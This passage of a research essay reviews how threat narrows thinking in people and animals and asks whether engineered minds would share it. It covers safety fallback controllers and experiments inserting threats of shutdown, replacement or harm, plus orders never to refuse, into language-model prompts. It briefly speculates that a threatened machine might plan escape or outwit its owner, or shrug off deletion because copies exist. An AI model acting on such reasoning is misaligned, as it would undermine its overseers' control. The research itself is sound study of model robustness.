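|---|---|---|---|
| Faster detection of danger | Fits | Can explain | Fits |
| Worse n-back performance | Fits | Counts against | Fits |
| Better at holding back a response | Fits | Can explain | Counts against |
| Planning unchanged under threat of shock | Can explain | Fits | Counts against |
| Better memory for a sequence of places | Can explain | Can explain | Counts against |
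| No general shift to habit | Counts against | Fits | Counts against |
| Slower decisions near a danger that stays put | Can explain | Fits | Counts against |

The by-product account does worst in the table, but it gives the most detailed explanation of the loss of working memory, which is the most consistent loss in people. Its defenders could also reconcile it with most of the results that count against it by proposing that the damage is limited to a few prefrontal circuits. They would then need to identify those circuits from the physiology rather than from which tasks got worse.

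The computational account predicts that people will keep planning rather than fall back on habit when thinking longer does not put them in more danger, as in nearly all these experiments. For the same reason, it gives no grounds to expect a loss of working memory. Its defenders can say that the brain sets aside capacity to watch for the shock, but watching achieves nothing when the volunteer can't prevent it, so they would also have to argue that the brain is following a rule that works well in other situations.

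The evolutionary account explains the combination of sharper senses, a better ability to keep still and worse working memory more naturally than the others. But some of its success comes from its flexibility. A shock that may arrive at any moment could count as a close threat, which should suppress planning, or as a merely possible one, which should not. Unless the account's defenders choose between these in advance, it can explain either result. The same applies to Li and colleagues' finding that a tastier reward made mice flee more readily when the disc was dark and easy to see. They attribute this to greater vigilance, and their model reproduces it because they fitted a higher sensitivity to threat for each better reward.

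The gains suggest that narrowing under threat is more than a breakdown. The evidence that the losses make these gains possible is much weaker, since it consists mainly of the finding that a hard memory task can reduce anxiety. The uncorrelated brain signals in the trading game count against such a link, as does the scanning experiment in which stress made students more vigilant without impairing their working memory.

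## What happens when the narrowing is blocked

On the evolutionary account, an animal that avoids the narrowing should escape less often. If it escapes just as often, the narrowing was not necessary for escape. Researchers can try to prevent the narrowing with a drug, with training, or by giving the animal control over the threat. The treatment must not hamper escape in some other way, such as by slowing the heart. Researchers have tried such treatments several times, but they mostly measured memory and learning rather than escape.

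### Stopping the shift to simpler learning

Cortisol acts on the brain through two kinds of receptor, and the drug spironolactone blocks one of them, the mineralocorticoid receptor. In *Mineralocorticoid Receptor Blockade Prevents Stress-Induced Modulation of Multiple Memory Systems*, Schwabe, Tegenthoff and colleagues (2013) gave 80 students either spironolactone or a placebo. Ninety minutes later, about half of each group held a hand in ice water for three minutes in front of an unfriendly experimenter, while the others used warm water unobserved.

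Half an hour later, all the students tried to predict the weather from cards. Each of the 100 trials showed one to three of four cards, and each card was followed by sunshine at a different rate, from about 24 per cent to about 76 per cent. People can learn the task by consciously working out what a single card means, which depends on the hippocampus, a region that stores memories of facts and events. They can also gradually learn how several cards together predict the weather, often without being able to explain it, which depends on the dorsal striatum, a region that also supports habits. The researchers inferred each student's strategy by comparing their answers with those that each strategy would produce.

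In students who took the placebo, stress increased the use of the gradual method and reduced what they could report about the cards, but did not change their accuracy. Spironolactone prevented this shift. Stressed students who had taken it predicted the weather less accurately than any of the other three groups, although the drug did not harm the performance of unstressed students. Schwabe and colleagues conclude that people need the shift to keep performing well after stress.

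That is decent evidence that the shift is useful, but not that the loss is. Stressed students knew less about the cards and had a less active hippocampus whether or not they had taken spironolactone, so the drug left the loss in place and blocked the shift that compensated for it. The result also counts against a tradeoff in which the striatum gains by taking resources from the hippocampus. In that case, blocking the gain should have helped the hippocampus recover, and it did not.

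The experiment has other weaknesses. Each group had only 18 or 19 students after exclusions, and the researchers could not identify a strategy for about half of the stressed students on spironolactone. The claim that these students went back to the conscious method is therefore based on about ten people. Spironolactone also raises cortisol, and according to *Brain mineralocorticoid receptor in health and disease*, the extra cortisol may act through the other receptor. Schwabe and colleagues found that their result barely held when they adjusted for differences in cortisol.

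The shift is also an odd example of narrowing, because stressed students favoured a method that uses several cards at once. They therefore relied on more cues, whereas Easterbrook's theory predicts fewer. The method is simpler only in that it takes less deliberate effort.

Experiments on mice come closer to measuring defence. *Top‐down and bottom‐up control of stress‐coping* describes mice that had to find the one hole in a board that led back to their home cage. Unstressed mice learned where the hole was from the layout of their surroundings. After a stressor, about half of the mice learned a fixed response to a cue instead. According to Vogel, Fernández and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive Adaptation under Stress*, the mice that switched did as well as unstressed ones, while those that kept using the layout learned worse. Blocking the receptor before the stressor prevented the switch, and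 the mice then learned much worse. (The other account reports only that their performance did not improve.)

Vogel and colleagues argue that the switch contributes to "optimal coping with the ongoing stressful event", though they accept it may do harm when a task requires flexibility. Finding the way home is a kind of escape, but nothing was chasing these mice. As with the students, the result shows that the fallback helps once stress has impaired the hippocampus, but not that the impairment itself helps.

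Vogel and colleagues describe a fear experiment in which spironolactone did seem to prevent the loss itself. People learned that a signal warned of something unpleasant, which came either while the signal was still on or after a gap. Stress reduced activity in the hippocampus during the gap, and spironolactone prevented this. Learning to use an early warning helps people defend themselves, so it is strange that a response that evolved for defence should weaken the brain activity that supports this learning.

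### Protecting working memory

The drugs that best protect working memory act on noradrenaline instead of cortisol. Datta and colleagues trained six rhesus monkeys to remember a location for a few seconds, then gave them FG7142, a drug that produces a stress response, raising cortisol and releasing noradrenaline in the prefrontal cortex. The researchers chose a dose that made the monkeys less accurate but left them willing to work. Betaxolol, which blocks one of noradrenaline's receptors, protected their memory when given beforehand, as did nimodipine, which blocks the calcium channels that this receptor opens.

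In this experiment, the treatment prevented the loss of working memory, and the monkeys performed better as a result. Stress therefore does not inevitably impair working memory, since blocking one kind of receptor or channel can protect it. But the monkeys had nothing to escape from, so the experiment could not show whether the loss would have been useful in real danger.

Propranolol, a drug that blocks the same receptor and a closely related one, has had comparable effects in people. *Learning and memory under stress* reports that it prevented stressed people from shifting towards habit, but this finding is uncertain because the shift itself has not replicated well. Propranolol also stopped cortisol from impairing recall of emotional memories. It does not seem to improve memory in general. In *Inferior frontal gyrus preserves working memory and emotional learning*, 36 people took either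 propranolol or a placebo before a working memory task, and the two groups were equally accurate at every level of difficulty.

People usually remember emotional material better than neutral material, especially after a dose of cortisol, but propranolol can remove that advantage. This may matter for defence, because someone who forgets what frightened him may walk into the same danger again. It is the closest evidence of a defensive drawback in the human drug experiments, though it concerns later memory rather than escape at the time.

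If high levels of noradrenaline and dopamine cause the shift to habit, raising them further should strengthen it. Van Ruitenbeek, Quaedflieg and colleagues (2021), in *Dopaminergic and noradrenergic modulation of stress-induced alterations in brain activation*, tested this with methylphenidate, a drug that raises both. One hundred people learned to press one of two buttons for each of six pictures to win chocolate or crisps. They later ate one of these foods until they were full, and then had to press the opposite button for any picture that led to it. Stress tended to make them worse at this. Methylphenidate changed how stress affected activity in several brain regions, but not how it affected behaviour. Each group had fewer than 25 people, so the study could have missed a modest effect. Still, the result suggests that these chemicals do not control the shift to habit as directly as they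 control working memory.

### How both drug results can be true

Stressed monkeys performed better on betaxolol, while stressed students performed worse on spironolactone. These results are compatible because the drugs block different steps in the response to stress. Betaxolol stops noradrenaline from weakening the prefrontal cortex, whereas spironolactone stops cortisol from engaging the striatum, which the brain uses to compensate when the prefrontal cortex is weakened.

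The tasks also differ in whether compensation is possible. Over 100 trials, a student can learn the cards gradually by habit instead of consciously. A monkey that has to remember a new location on every trial cannot rely on habit, because the right answer keeps changing. The payroll clerk could fill in a standard timesheet by habit, but he could not recover a forgotten running total that way.

If this explanation is right, spironolactone should not protect working memory under stress. Vogel and colleagues report that working memory was worst in people who had both taken the drug and gone through a stressful social test. *Mineralocorticoid Receptor Antagonists and Cognitive Outcomes in Cardiovascular Disease and Beyond*, a review of trials, also describes harm to working memory under stress. But *Brain mineralocorticoid receptor in health and disease* lists working memory among the abilities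 that blocking the receptor leaves unchanged, so the harm is not certain.

The same receptor also seems to be responsible for one of the gains, the improvement in holding back a response (Schwabe, Höffken and colleagues, 2013, *Stress-induced enhancement of response inhibition depends on mineralocorticoid receptor activation*). So cortisol may produce that gain through one receptor while noradrenaline produces the loss of working memory through another. If so, a drug like betaxolol might remove the loss and keep the gain, which would be strong evidence against a tradeoff between these two abilities. But the drug might also weaken the gain, because many of cortisol's effects on memory depend on noradrenaline. Testing both abilities in the same people, with and without the drug, would show which happens.

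### Threats that the victim can stop

An animal may also avoid the loss if it can control the stressor. Datta and Arnsten credit Steven Maier's early work with showing that a stressor causes cognitive deficits because the animal cannot control it. This fits their report that controllable stressors do not release dopamine in the prefrontal cortex.

Experimenters use three groups to separate the effect of control from the effect of the stressor. The first hears an unpleasant noise and can switch it off. The second hears the same noise for the same length of time but cannot switch it off, and the third hears no noise. *Neurocognitive effects of stress* reports an experiment of this kind in which unpredictable, inescapable noise made college students worse at solving anagrams and, in a later task, at learning to escape.

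The second result fits poorly with the evolutionary account. If people lose mental capacity in exchange for better defence, they should be better at learning to escape, or at least no worse. A defender of the account could reply that people who have learned that nothing works benefit from saving effort. That might explain why they give up, but saving effort is a different benefit from escaping faster.

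A coerced worker, like the payroll clerk, can often prevent the harm by working well. Volunteers waiting for an electric shock usually cannot prevent it through good performance, so shock experiments may overstate how much working memory a coerced worker would lose.

However, control does not always prevent a loss. Yerkes and Dodson's mice could avoid every shock by choosing the white box, yet strong shocks slowed their learning when the boxes were hard to tell apart. The monkeys that choked on jackpot trials also had full control over whether they earned the reward. In both cases, control depended on doing something difficult. Someone who doubts he can do the work has little control over the threat, even if the coercer would keep his word. A coercer would therefore lose more on difficult work than on easy work.

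The controllable stressors in these experiments also give quick feedback, since the noise stops when the student does the right thing, whereas the clerk may wait days to find out whether he made a mistake. An experimenter could measure how much control helps by giving one group shocks only for errors on a memory task. Each person in a second group would get the same shocks at the same moments as a partner in the first, regardless of their own answers. If control protects working memory, the first group should remember more.

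### Practice

*Learning and memory under stress* recommends that pilots and doctors practise emergency procedures until they are automatic, because stress impairs flexible recall. This advice is sensible, but it is based on laboratory findings about memory, not on a trial that trained people and then measured their performance under stress.

Even a successful trial might not show that training prevents narrowing. A pilot who has practised a procedure hundreds of times needs little working memory to carry it out, so he may do it well even while stress impairs his working memory. To test whether training protects working memory, researchers would have to give trained and untrained pilots an unfamiliar problem under threat. If the trained pilots did better only on the procedures they had practised, training would have reduced their need for working memory without protecting it.

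### Who loses less

People differ in how much stress affects them, partly for genetic reasons. Datta and Arnsten report that how much violent images impair working memory depends on a person's version of the gene for COMT, an enzyme that breaks down catecholamines. People whose version leaves more catecholamines in the brain showed greater prefrontal dysfunction.

In *Induced-anxiety differentially disrupts working memory in generalized anxiety disorder*, Vytal, Arkin and colleagues (2016) tested whether having an anxiety disorder also changes the effect of threat. They gave the n-back task to 30 patients and 30 healthy people under threat of shock, suspecting that a demanding task would protect the patients less than it protects healthy people. Threat did disrupt working memory differently in the two groups.

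Which sex is more affected by stress depends on the ability. Female rats with circulating oestrogen lose more prefrontal function under stress than males do, but in the hole-board experiments, female mice kept using the layout of their surroundings after stress. The species and tasks differ, but the contrast is another hint that stress affects working memory and learning strategy through separate mechanisms.

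Wirz, Reuter and colleagues (2017) also tested whether people need the shift in learning strategy to perform well. In *A Haplotype Associated with Enhanced Mineralocorticoid Receptor Expression Facilitates the Stress-Induced Shift*, they compared people with and without a common set of gene variants that makes the mineralocorticoid receptor more active. About three-quarters of their participants carried these variants. In the first of two experiments, 252 people did either a mock job interview with difficult mental arithmetic or an easy version of both, and then learned to predict the weather from cards.

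Among carriers whose strategy the researchers could identify, stress raised the share using several cards at once from 71 to 87 per cent. Non-carriers showed no significant shift. Neither stress nor the gene affected accuracy, although stressed non-carriers should have made more mistakes if people needed the shift to perform well under stress. A second experiment with 128 people gave similar results.

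This seems to contradict the spironolactone experiment, but non-carriers may have had less to compensate for. In the second experiment, brain scans showed that stress reduced hippocampal activity particularly in carriers. People whose hippocampus keeps working under stress may not need a fallback. If so, some people go through the same stressful interview without the loss or any visible harm to their performance on this task.

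However, the evidence that non-carriers do not shift is weak. In the second experiment, the link between stress and strategy was nearly as strong in non-carriers as in carriers (0.19 against 0.21, on a scale from 0 to 1). There were only 30 non-carriers, so a real shift could easily have missed statistical significance. The researchers also did not test whether either group was better at avoiding danger.

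### The missing experiment

None of these experiments blocked the narrowing and then measured escape from a predator or a comparable danger. An experiment that did would compare animals with and without the drug, both in safety and under threat, and measure working memory as well as escape. Some escapes should require only a dash to a visible shelter, and others a detour that the animal has to remember.

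The experimenters would have to put betaxolol directly into the prefrontal cortex. In the bloodstream, it also blocks the receptors that make the heart pump harder in an emergency, so a treated animal might run more slowly for reasons unrelated to thinking. If the narrowing is a tradeoff, animals treated this way should remember more but escape less often overall. If they escape just as often on the simple dash and more often on the detour, the loss of working memory that the drug prevents is harmful.

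A finding of no difference would be harder to interpret, because a benefit large enough for natural selection to favour may be too small for a laboratory experiment to detect. In the worked example of the animal choosing an escape route, moving capacity from thinking to watchfulness raised the chance of survival only from 0.78 to 0.81. An experimenter would need about 2,800 animals in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference.

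Testing each animal many times would reduce the number of animals needed, but they soon learn when a threat is not real, as the mice did with the expanding disc.

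## Which of the brain's limits an engineered mind would share

Experiments on animals could show whether losing working memory under threat helps them escape, but not whether an engineered mind would lose it too. That depends on which of the brain's limits cause the narrowing and whether an engineered mind would share them. The explanations of narrowing rely on seven such limits.

| Limit | Would an engineered mind have it? | Why |
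|---|---|---|
| Deadlines | Must, if the danger can strike while it thinks | All computation takes time |
| Fixed total computation | Need not | Capacity is finite at any moment, but designers can add more |
| One line of thought at a time | May | One network may struggle with two tasks, but a second network can run beside it |
| Widely broadcast chemicals | Need not | Designers can send a signal only to the parts that need it |
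| Short energy supply | May | Batteries and heat limit some machines |
| Runaway excitation | May | It depends on how the machine stores memories |
| Inherited design | Need not | Designers can start afresh, though they often reuse old parts |

### The limits one by one

Deadlines affect machines because the world can change while they compute. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, tested language models on three video games that kept running while the models reasoned. The researchers measured time in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model produces. An agent that planned at length scored 0.92 out of 1 when the game advanced every 32,000 tokens, but only 0.05 when it advanced every 4,000. In one game, the agent steered a snake into a wall because it was following a plan for a position the snake had already left.

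Training under time pressure can greatly reduce this loss. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained a small language model on games that kept running while it reasoned, and sped the games up as training went on. When they cut the time per step from 400 tokens to 50, the model lost 18 per cent of its reward on the kinds of task it had trained on, while a model trained on games that paused lost at least 97 per cent. Even at the highest speed, the model trained under time pressure did at least as well as one that acted without reasoning, so a machine facing a deadline can shorten its reasoning rather than abandon it.

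The total computation available is much less fixed in a machine than in a brain. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, points out that each person has a single brain of fixed capacity, whereas computer scientists who are short of time often just use more computation. A machine's capacity is still finite at any given moment, so a machine that is fully occupied when a threat appears has to drop some of its work. But a designer can leave some capacity free, because spare processors, unlike spare neurons, can do other work or stay switched off until the machine needs them.

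Doing one thing at a time may partly result from how networks learn. A network of real or artificial neurons learns related tasks faster if they share internal representations, but those tasks then interfere with each other when the network does them together. *Efficiency of learning vs. processing* (2020) describes this as a fundamental tradeoff. Making the network bigger does not relax it, according to *Topological limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures* (2017), because the number of tasks a network can be expected to do at once is strictly limited. But training can manage the tradeoff. In *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (2020), researchers controlled whether a deep network shared its representations by training it on tasks singly or together.

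These results concern a single network, but a designer can run two. Wen and colleagues built an agent in which one model planned without interruption while another read the unfinished plan and chose a move before the game advanced. As time pressure rose, the agent's score fell only from 0.90 to 0.58. Two models need more computation than one, so the result partly reflects extra capacity. It also weakens Simon's argument that a mind must interrupt itself to handle something urgent, since this agent could react to a hazard while it continued planning.

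A machine doesn't need alarm chemicals that spread throughout it. Its designer can send an alarm to the part that detects danger without disturbing working memory. But a threat can still have a similarly broad effect in some machines. If a language model's instructions contain a threat, that text can influence every later step of its computation.

Saving energy was a poor explanation for narrowing in brains, but it could be a better one for some machines. The processors on which Schneider and colleagues trained their model can each draw about 700 watts, 35 times as much as a human brain. A battery-powered robot might benefit from running such a processor at lower power while it fled. Heat and voltage matter too. Guo and Baruah (2013), in *Mixed-criticality scheduling upon non-monitored varying-speed processors*, aim to keep the more important jobs running correctly on processors that slow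 down when conditions change and cannot detect the slowdown. A machine in a building with ample power and cooling does not have these problems.

Runaway excitation is a risk in any memory that depends on units exciting one another with a gain close to 1, as some artificial networks do. Some ordinary computer memory also uses feedback loops, but each loop settles at one of two fixed voltages, so its activity can't grow without limit. If stress weakens prefrontal neurons because their circuits need a brake on excitation, a machine with ordinary computer memory would not need one.

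Engineers, unlike evolution, can discard an old design completely, but they often keep one because it has worked before. An engineered mind could therefore inherit human weaknesses if its designers copied it from a human brain or trained it on human behaviour.

### Danger now and punishment later

Deadlines are the only limit in the table that every mind must face, and they justify narrowing only when taking longer to think adds risk, as it does for an animal near a predator. But if the payroll clerk's supervisor checks the figures on Friday, another ten minutes of thought on Wednesday does not bring the punishment closer, and may prevent it by catching a mistake. In the worked example of the animal choosing an escape route, the best thinking time has no upper limit when the attack rate is zero.

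Schneider and colleagues make the same distinction in their definitions. They call an environment real-time if it changes while the agent reasons, and the time pressure depends on how long the change takes. If the agent can finish reasoning before the change, the environment is effectively static. A punishment on Friday therefore puts little time pressure on a mind that can check the payroll in an hour.

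Some threats of punishment do penalize delay. If the supervisor docks an hour's pay for every hour the payroll is late, the clerk should stop checking when another hour of checking is likely to save him less than an hour's pay. A noon deadline also gives him less time to think, but it would do the same if the supervisor had promised him a bonus instead of threatening him. To measure the effect of the threat, an experimenter has to remove it and keep the deadline the same.

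Or the supervisor may be so erratic that he could fire the clerk at any moment, much as a predator could attack at any moment. Even then, hurrying to finish the payroll protects the clerk only if the supervisor is less likely to fire him once it is done.

### Narrowing that engineers choose

Engineers sometimes build systems that switch to simpler behaviour in danger. The best-known method is the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a system with a complex controller that performs well but is not guaranteed to be safe, a simple controller that engineers trust, and a monitor that selects which controller to use.

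Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the idea with sorting a list. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but cannot prove the same of a fast one. They run the fast program first, and a simple checker tests whether its output is in order. If the output is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The system therefore always sorts correctly, even when the fast program fails. The Boeing 777 applies the same principle. Its normal flight controller is new and complex, and its backup uses control laws developed for the older 747.

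*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in which the complex controller was a person. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic system predicted a crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. It could make only this one manoeuvre, and it gave control back once the aircraft was on a safe path.

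The monitor has to switch to the backup controller while recovery is still possible. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit anything but can no longer stop. A weak backup has to take over early, so improving it lets the complex controller stay in control longer. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, do this by switching between several backup controllers. More computing power can also help, because the system can simulate its recovery while running instead of relying only on limits engineers calculated beforehand. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes a variant that passes some information from the safe controller to the complex one to prevent unnecessary switches.

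Simplex narrows for a reason unrelated to time. It falls back on simple behaviour because nobody can prove the complex behaviour is safe, and faster processors alone would not change that. A similar argument might apply to brains. Natural selection has tested an animal's reflexes over many generations, while a plan the animal has just made may contain a mistake. An engineered mind might need a fallback for the same reason if its designers do not fully trust its reasoning.

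But this differs from the narrowing in frightened people. The monitor takes control away from the complex controller without damaging it, so nothing in the design corresponds to a loss of working memory. In versions that hand control back as soon as the danger has passed, the complex controller has to keep computing throughout. The fallback also works only if a simple action can avert the harm, as pulling up does for an aircraft, so it would not help with a task like producing a correct payroll.

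Mixed-criticality scheduling deals with a shortage of processing time. Cars and aircraft increasingly run important and unimportant jobs on the same hardware to reduce cost, space, weight, heat and power use (Burns and Davis, 2022, *Mixed Criticality Systems*). In the standard approach, engineers give each job a time allowance and the important jobs a second, longer one as a precaution. If an important job exceeds its first allowance, the system may drop the unimportant jobs so that the important ones still finish on time.

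Suppose a processor has to run flight control and then a map display every 10 milliseconds. Flight control normally takes up to 4 milliseconds but is allowed up to 8 as a precaution. The map takes 5. Normally the two jobs need at most 9 milliseconds, so both fit. If flight control is still running after 4 milliseconds, the two might need 13, so the scheduler drops the map.

Extra capacity can prevent this. In the example, when flight control overruns, up to 9 milliseconds of work remain and there are 6 milliseconds left to do it. If the processor runs 1.5 times as fast from that moment, both jobs finish. *Run and Be Safe* (Huang, Kumar and colleagues, 2015) shows that a temporary speed-up protects the important jobs, improves service for the others and helps the system return to normal sooner. *Precise Scheduling of Mixed-Criticality Tasks by Varying Processor Speed* (Bhuiyan, Guo and colleagues,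 2019) describes how varying the speed lets the system schedule every job in full. Other schemes move the less important jobs to another processor. Burns and Davis report that systems engineers often object to dropping jobs, and that many designs now slow them down or shorten them instead.

The scheduler also drops whatever its designers ranked lowest. If an engineered mind faced punishment for payroll mistakes, a sensible designer would rank the payroll near the top, and a shortage of time would interrupt something else. The frightened clerk, by contrast, loses his running total in the job he is afraid of getting wrong.

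### Agents with a stress setting

Designers can also make an agent plan less under stress simply because people seem to. Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents*, built simulated people who do household tasks. Each has scores from 0 to 10 for stress, depletion (worn-out self-control) and mental load, which a language model updates after every action. One part of the agent proposes actions that would serve its goal, and another looks up habits that fit the situation. The agent then takes the action with the highest value of

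wQ + (1 − w)H, where w = ρ(1 − F)

Here Q is how well the agent expects the action to serve its goal, H is the strength of the habit, ρ is the agent's usual preference for planning, and F is the interference from the agent's psychological state. At a stress score of 7, stress interferes on about 63 per cent of steps, and F is then at least 0.71.

Suppose an agent with ρ = 0.5 is cleaning a kitchen and sees a snack. Wiping the table has Q = 0.9 and H = 0, while eating the snack has Q = 0.2 and H = 0.6. Without interference, wiping the table scores higher, 0.45 to 0.40. When F is 0.71, eating the snack scores higher, 0.54 to 0.13.

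Bao and colleagues compared agents that started with all three scores at 3 with agents that started with one score at 7. Averaged over the three kinds of strain, habitual actions made up 41 per cent of the total in the first group and 53 per cent in the second. When the researchers removed F, the shares were nearly equal, at 36 and 37 per cent. The shift towards habit therefore came from F, a programmed setting that the designers could delete.

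This narrowing saves no computation, because the agent still predicts the consequences of every action it is considering, including the habitual one, and then gives those predictions less weight. The narrowing is meant to make the agents look human, and in a blind comparison 35 of 53 people found them more human-like than a version without habits. The agents are not evidence of what stress does to real people, because the researchers set the strength of the effect using a 2011 experiment by Schwabe and Wolf, in which stressed people kept choosing actions that were no longer rewarding.

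### Why a threatened machine might narrow anyway

An engineered mind with none of the brain's special weaknesses could still do worse work under threat, because the threat gives it something else to think about. It might look for a way to escape, work out how to appease the threatener, or watch for signs that the harm is about to happen. This is the strongest objection to the idea that a machine could be threatened without losing capacity, because the objection requires only that the mind plans, has finite computation and wants to avoid the harm.

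If watching the supervisor takes a fixed amount of computation, this diversion would matter less to a mind with more capacity. Suppose it takes as much as three payroll checks an hour. A mind that can do ten checks an hour is left with seven, while one that can do a thousand is left with 997. But planning against an intelligent opponent could use far more. A chess program can almost always use more search, and a mind trying to outwit its owner might too. In that case, adding capacity would not guarantee the payroll a fixed share of it.

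Two things would limit how much the threat diverts the mind from its task. If good work reliably prevents the punishment, the best way to appease the supervisor is to get the payroll right, so the threat and the task compete much less. Performance should suffer most when the mind doubts that good work will protect it. A designer could also reserve computation for the payroll. Mixed-criticality systems already limit each job to an allowance of computing time, and the same method could cap the time a mind spent on the supervisor, provided the designer could tell which thoughts were about the supervisor.

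A designer might try to remove the diversion by making the mind indifferent to harm, but then the threat would not work either. Machines that can be copied might also be hard to threaten. Griffiths remarks that being eaten by a tiger may not be a bad outcome for a system that can pass on what it has learned to another copy. Similarly, a mind with many copies may have little reason to obey or worry if someone threatens to delete one of them.

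Diverted thought differs from the impairment that Arnsten and colleagues describe in the prefrontal cortex, because the capacity is still there and the mind can use it for other work again when the threat ends. If diversion fully explains the loss, the loss should shrink when the machine has spare capacity, and an experimenter who could track its computation should find the missing share being used to think about the source of the threat.

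An emulated human brain would be an exception to the claim that machines need not share the brain's weaknesses. An emulation is a computer simulation of a person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. An accurate emulation would include the receptors and potassium channels through which stress weakens prefrontal neurons, so a threat would reduce its working memory as it does the person's. Running the simulation ten times faster would help it meet deadlines but would not stop it from losing track of a running total under threat.

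An emulation would start with the human response, but its operators could in principle change it by switching off the noradrenaline receptor that betaxolol blocked in the stressed monkeys, and only in the prefrontal cortex. They could also run the same emulated person from the same starting point with and without the change, which no experimenter can do with an animal.

A mind trained on human behaviour might learn to narrow its thinking under threat without sharing the biology. If frightened people in its training data make careless mistakes, a system that learns to predict what people do could plausibly make such mistakes itself when someone threatens it. But it may not learn this impairment well from the data, because novels often describe panic, while records of routine work such as payrolls rarely note whether the worker was being threatened. The system might learn to sound frightened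 while adding up as accurately as before. Later training that rewards correct answers could also remove the mistakes, much as practice under time pressure helped the game-playing models. Researchers have begun to test these possibilities by putting threats into the instructions they give to language models.

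## What threats do to present language models

Most threats that researchers have put into instructions for language models have barely changed how accurately the models answer questions. The effects were larger when the threat came with an order, or when researchers directly altered a model's internal activity. Few of these effects look like the narrowing that threat causes in people.

### Stress and threats on standard tests

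*StressPrompt* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), an early experiment, seemed to show that language models, like humans, do best under moderate stress. The researchers wrote 100 prompts (instruction texts) evoking more or less stressful circumstances, and 20 people rated the stress in each from 1 to 10. The researchers then tested seven models on knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, with these prompts as standing instructions.

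The clearest curve came from Llama-3-8B, a small model. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it scored 27.5 per cent with the least stressful prompts, 56.0 per cent at level 5 and 53.0 per cent at level 10. Guessing among four options would give 25 per cent, and the model scored only 35 per cent when its instructions just told it to be helpful. The calmer prompts may therefore have stopped it from answering in the expected form, a problem that has little to do with stress. The 3-point drop after the peak was smaller than the typical variation between prompts at the same level. Phi-3, another small model, scored about 70 per cent at every level.

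The rise at low stress may be an artifact, and the fall at high stress is very small. Shen and colleagues compare their results with the single inverted U and cite Diamond and colleagues, who consider that version of the Yerkes-Dodson law a misstatement.

Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, has said that "models tend to do better if you threaten them". Researchers at the Wharton business school tested this claim in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025). They tested five models from Google and OpenAI on 198 PhD-level science questions and 100 engineering questions, asking each question 25 times with each of nine prompts. One prompt added "If you get this wrong, I will punch you!" and others threatened to kick a puppy or report the model to HR. One offered a $1,000 tip and another a $1 trillion tip. Another was written as an email warning that the model would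 be shut down and replaced unless it answered correctly in all of 100 trials.

Neither threats nor tips had a meaningful overall effect. The email sharply lowered both Google models' scores on the engineering questions, because the models responded to the email and ignored the questions. Any irrelevant email might have distracted them in this way. A story about a mother who needed cancer treatment raised one model's engineering score by almost 10 points and did little for the others.

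Meincke and colleagues also report that accuracy on individual questions rose by as much as 36 percentage points or fell by as much as 35, depending on the prompt. Chance could explain much of this. If a model gets a question right half the time, two sets of 25 attempts will differ by at least 36 points in about one comparison in 65, and the experiment allowed thousands of comparisons.

Some reports of larger effects measure something other than accuracy. *Analysis of Threat-Based Manipulation in Large Language Models* (Samancioglu, 2025) reports "improvements" of up to 1,336 per cent under threat, but that figure refers to the use of formal language. The other measures included length and tone, and none checked whether an answer was correct.

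*TEMPER* (2026) gives an example of frightening language in the problem itself. Llama-3.1-8B had to count children standing 8 to a row, with 7 rows for each of 5 schools, and correctly answered 280. A fearful version full of "trembling figures" had 7 rows "divided among 5 different Schools". The model answered 56, apparently by skipping a step, but the changed wording arguably makes 56 the right answer.

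### An order never to refuse

The largest losses come from an experiment that combined threats with orders. Kumar (2026), in *The Compliance Trap*, tested 11 models from eight companies on 291 tasks. In 133 of these, the model had to answer a multiple-choice question or recognise that it had no answer. In 125 it had to find errors in a draft solution, and in 33 it had to notice that a request was ambiguous and ask what it meant. Each model attempted every task three times in each condition, producing 67,221 scored records.

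Kumar wrote 30 threats to the model's survival or independence, such as threats to shut it down, replace it or change its goals. Each had a harmless counterpart of similar length. The command given to the model depended on the task. For the multiple-choice questions, the command included the words "Do not refuse to answer or claim insufficient information." For the ambiguous requests, it forbade the model to ask for clarification. For the draft solutions, it stated that the solution was correct and forbade the model to claim otherwise.

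Two of the six conditions had neither a threat nor an order, and one of these included extra neutral text to check whether length mattered. Two had a threat without an order, one had both, and one had the order with a harmless message. A threat without an order changed accuracy by less than 3 percentage points in every model, compared with neutral text. The order had much larger effects, with or without a threat:

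| Model | Accuracy with neither (%) | Change with threat and order (points) | Change with harmless message and order (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.3 | −30.2 | −9.3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.1 | −20.8 | −17.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.4 | −19.2 | −12.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.1 | −17.8 | −8.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.0 | −16.2 | −26.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 70.6 | −14.9 | −5.5 |
| Qwen3-80B | 78.6 | −13.6 | −12.8 |
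| GPT-5.4 | 78.5 | −11.9 | −15.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.7 | −1.3 | −2.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.3 | +0.2 | −2.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 66.1 | +1.0 | −3.4 |

Kumar ran the harmless version separately and measured its changes against a new baseline, so small differences between the last two columns mean little. The same eight models lost accuracy in both columns.

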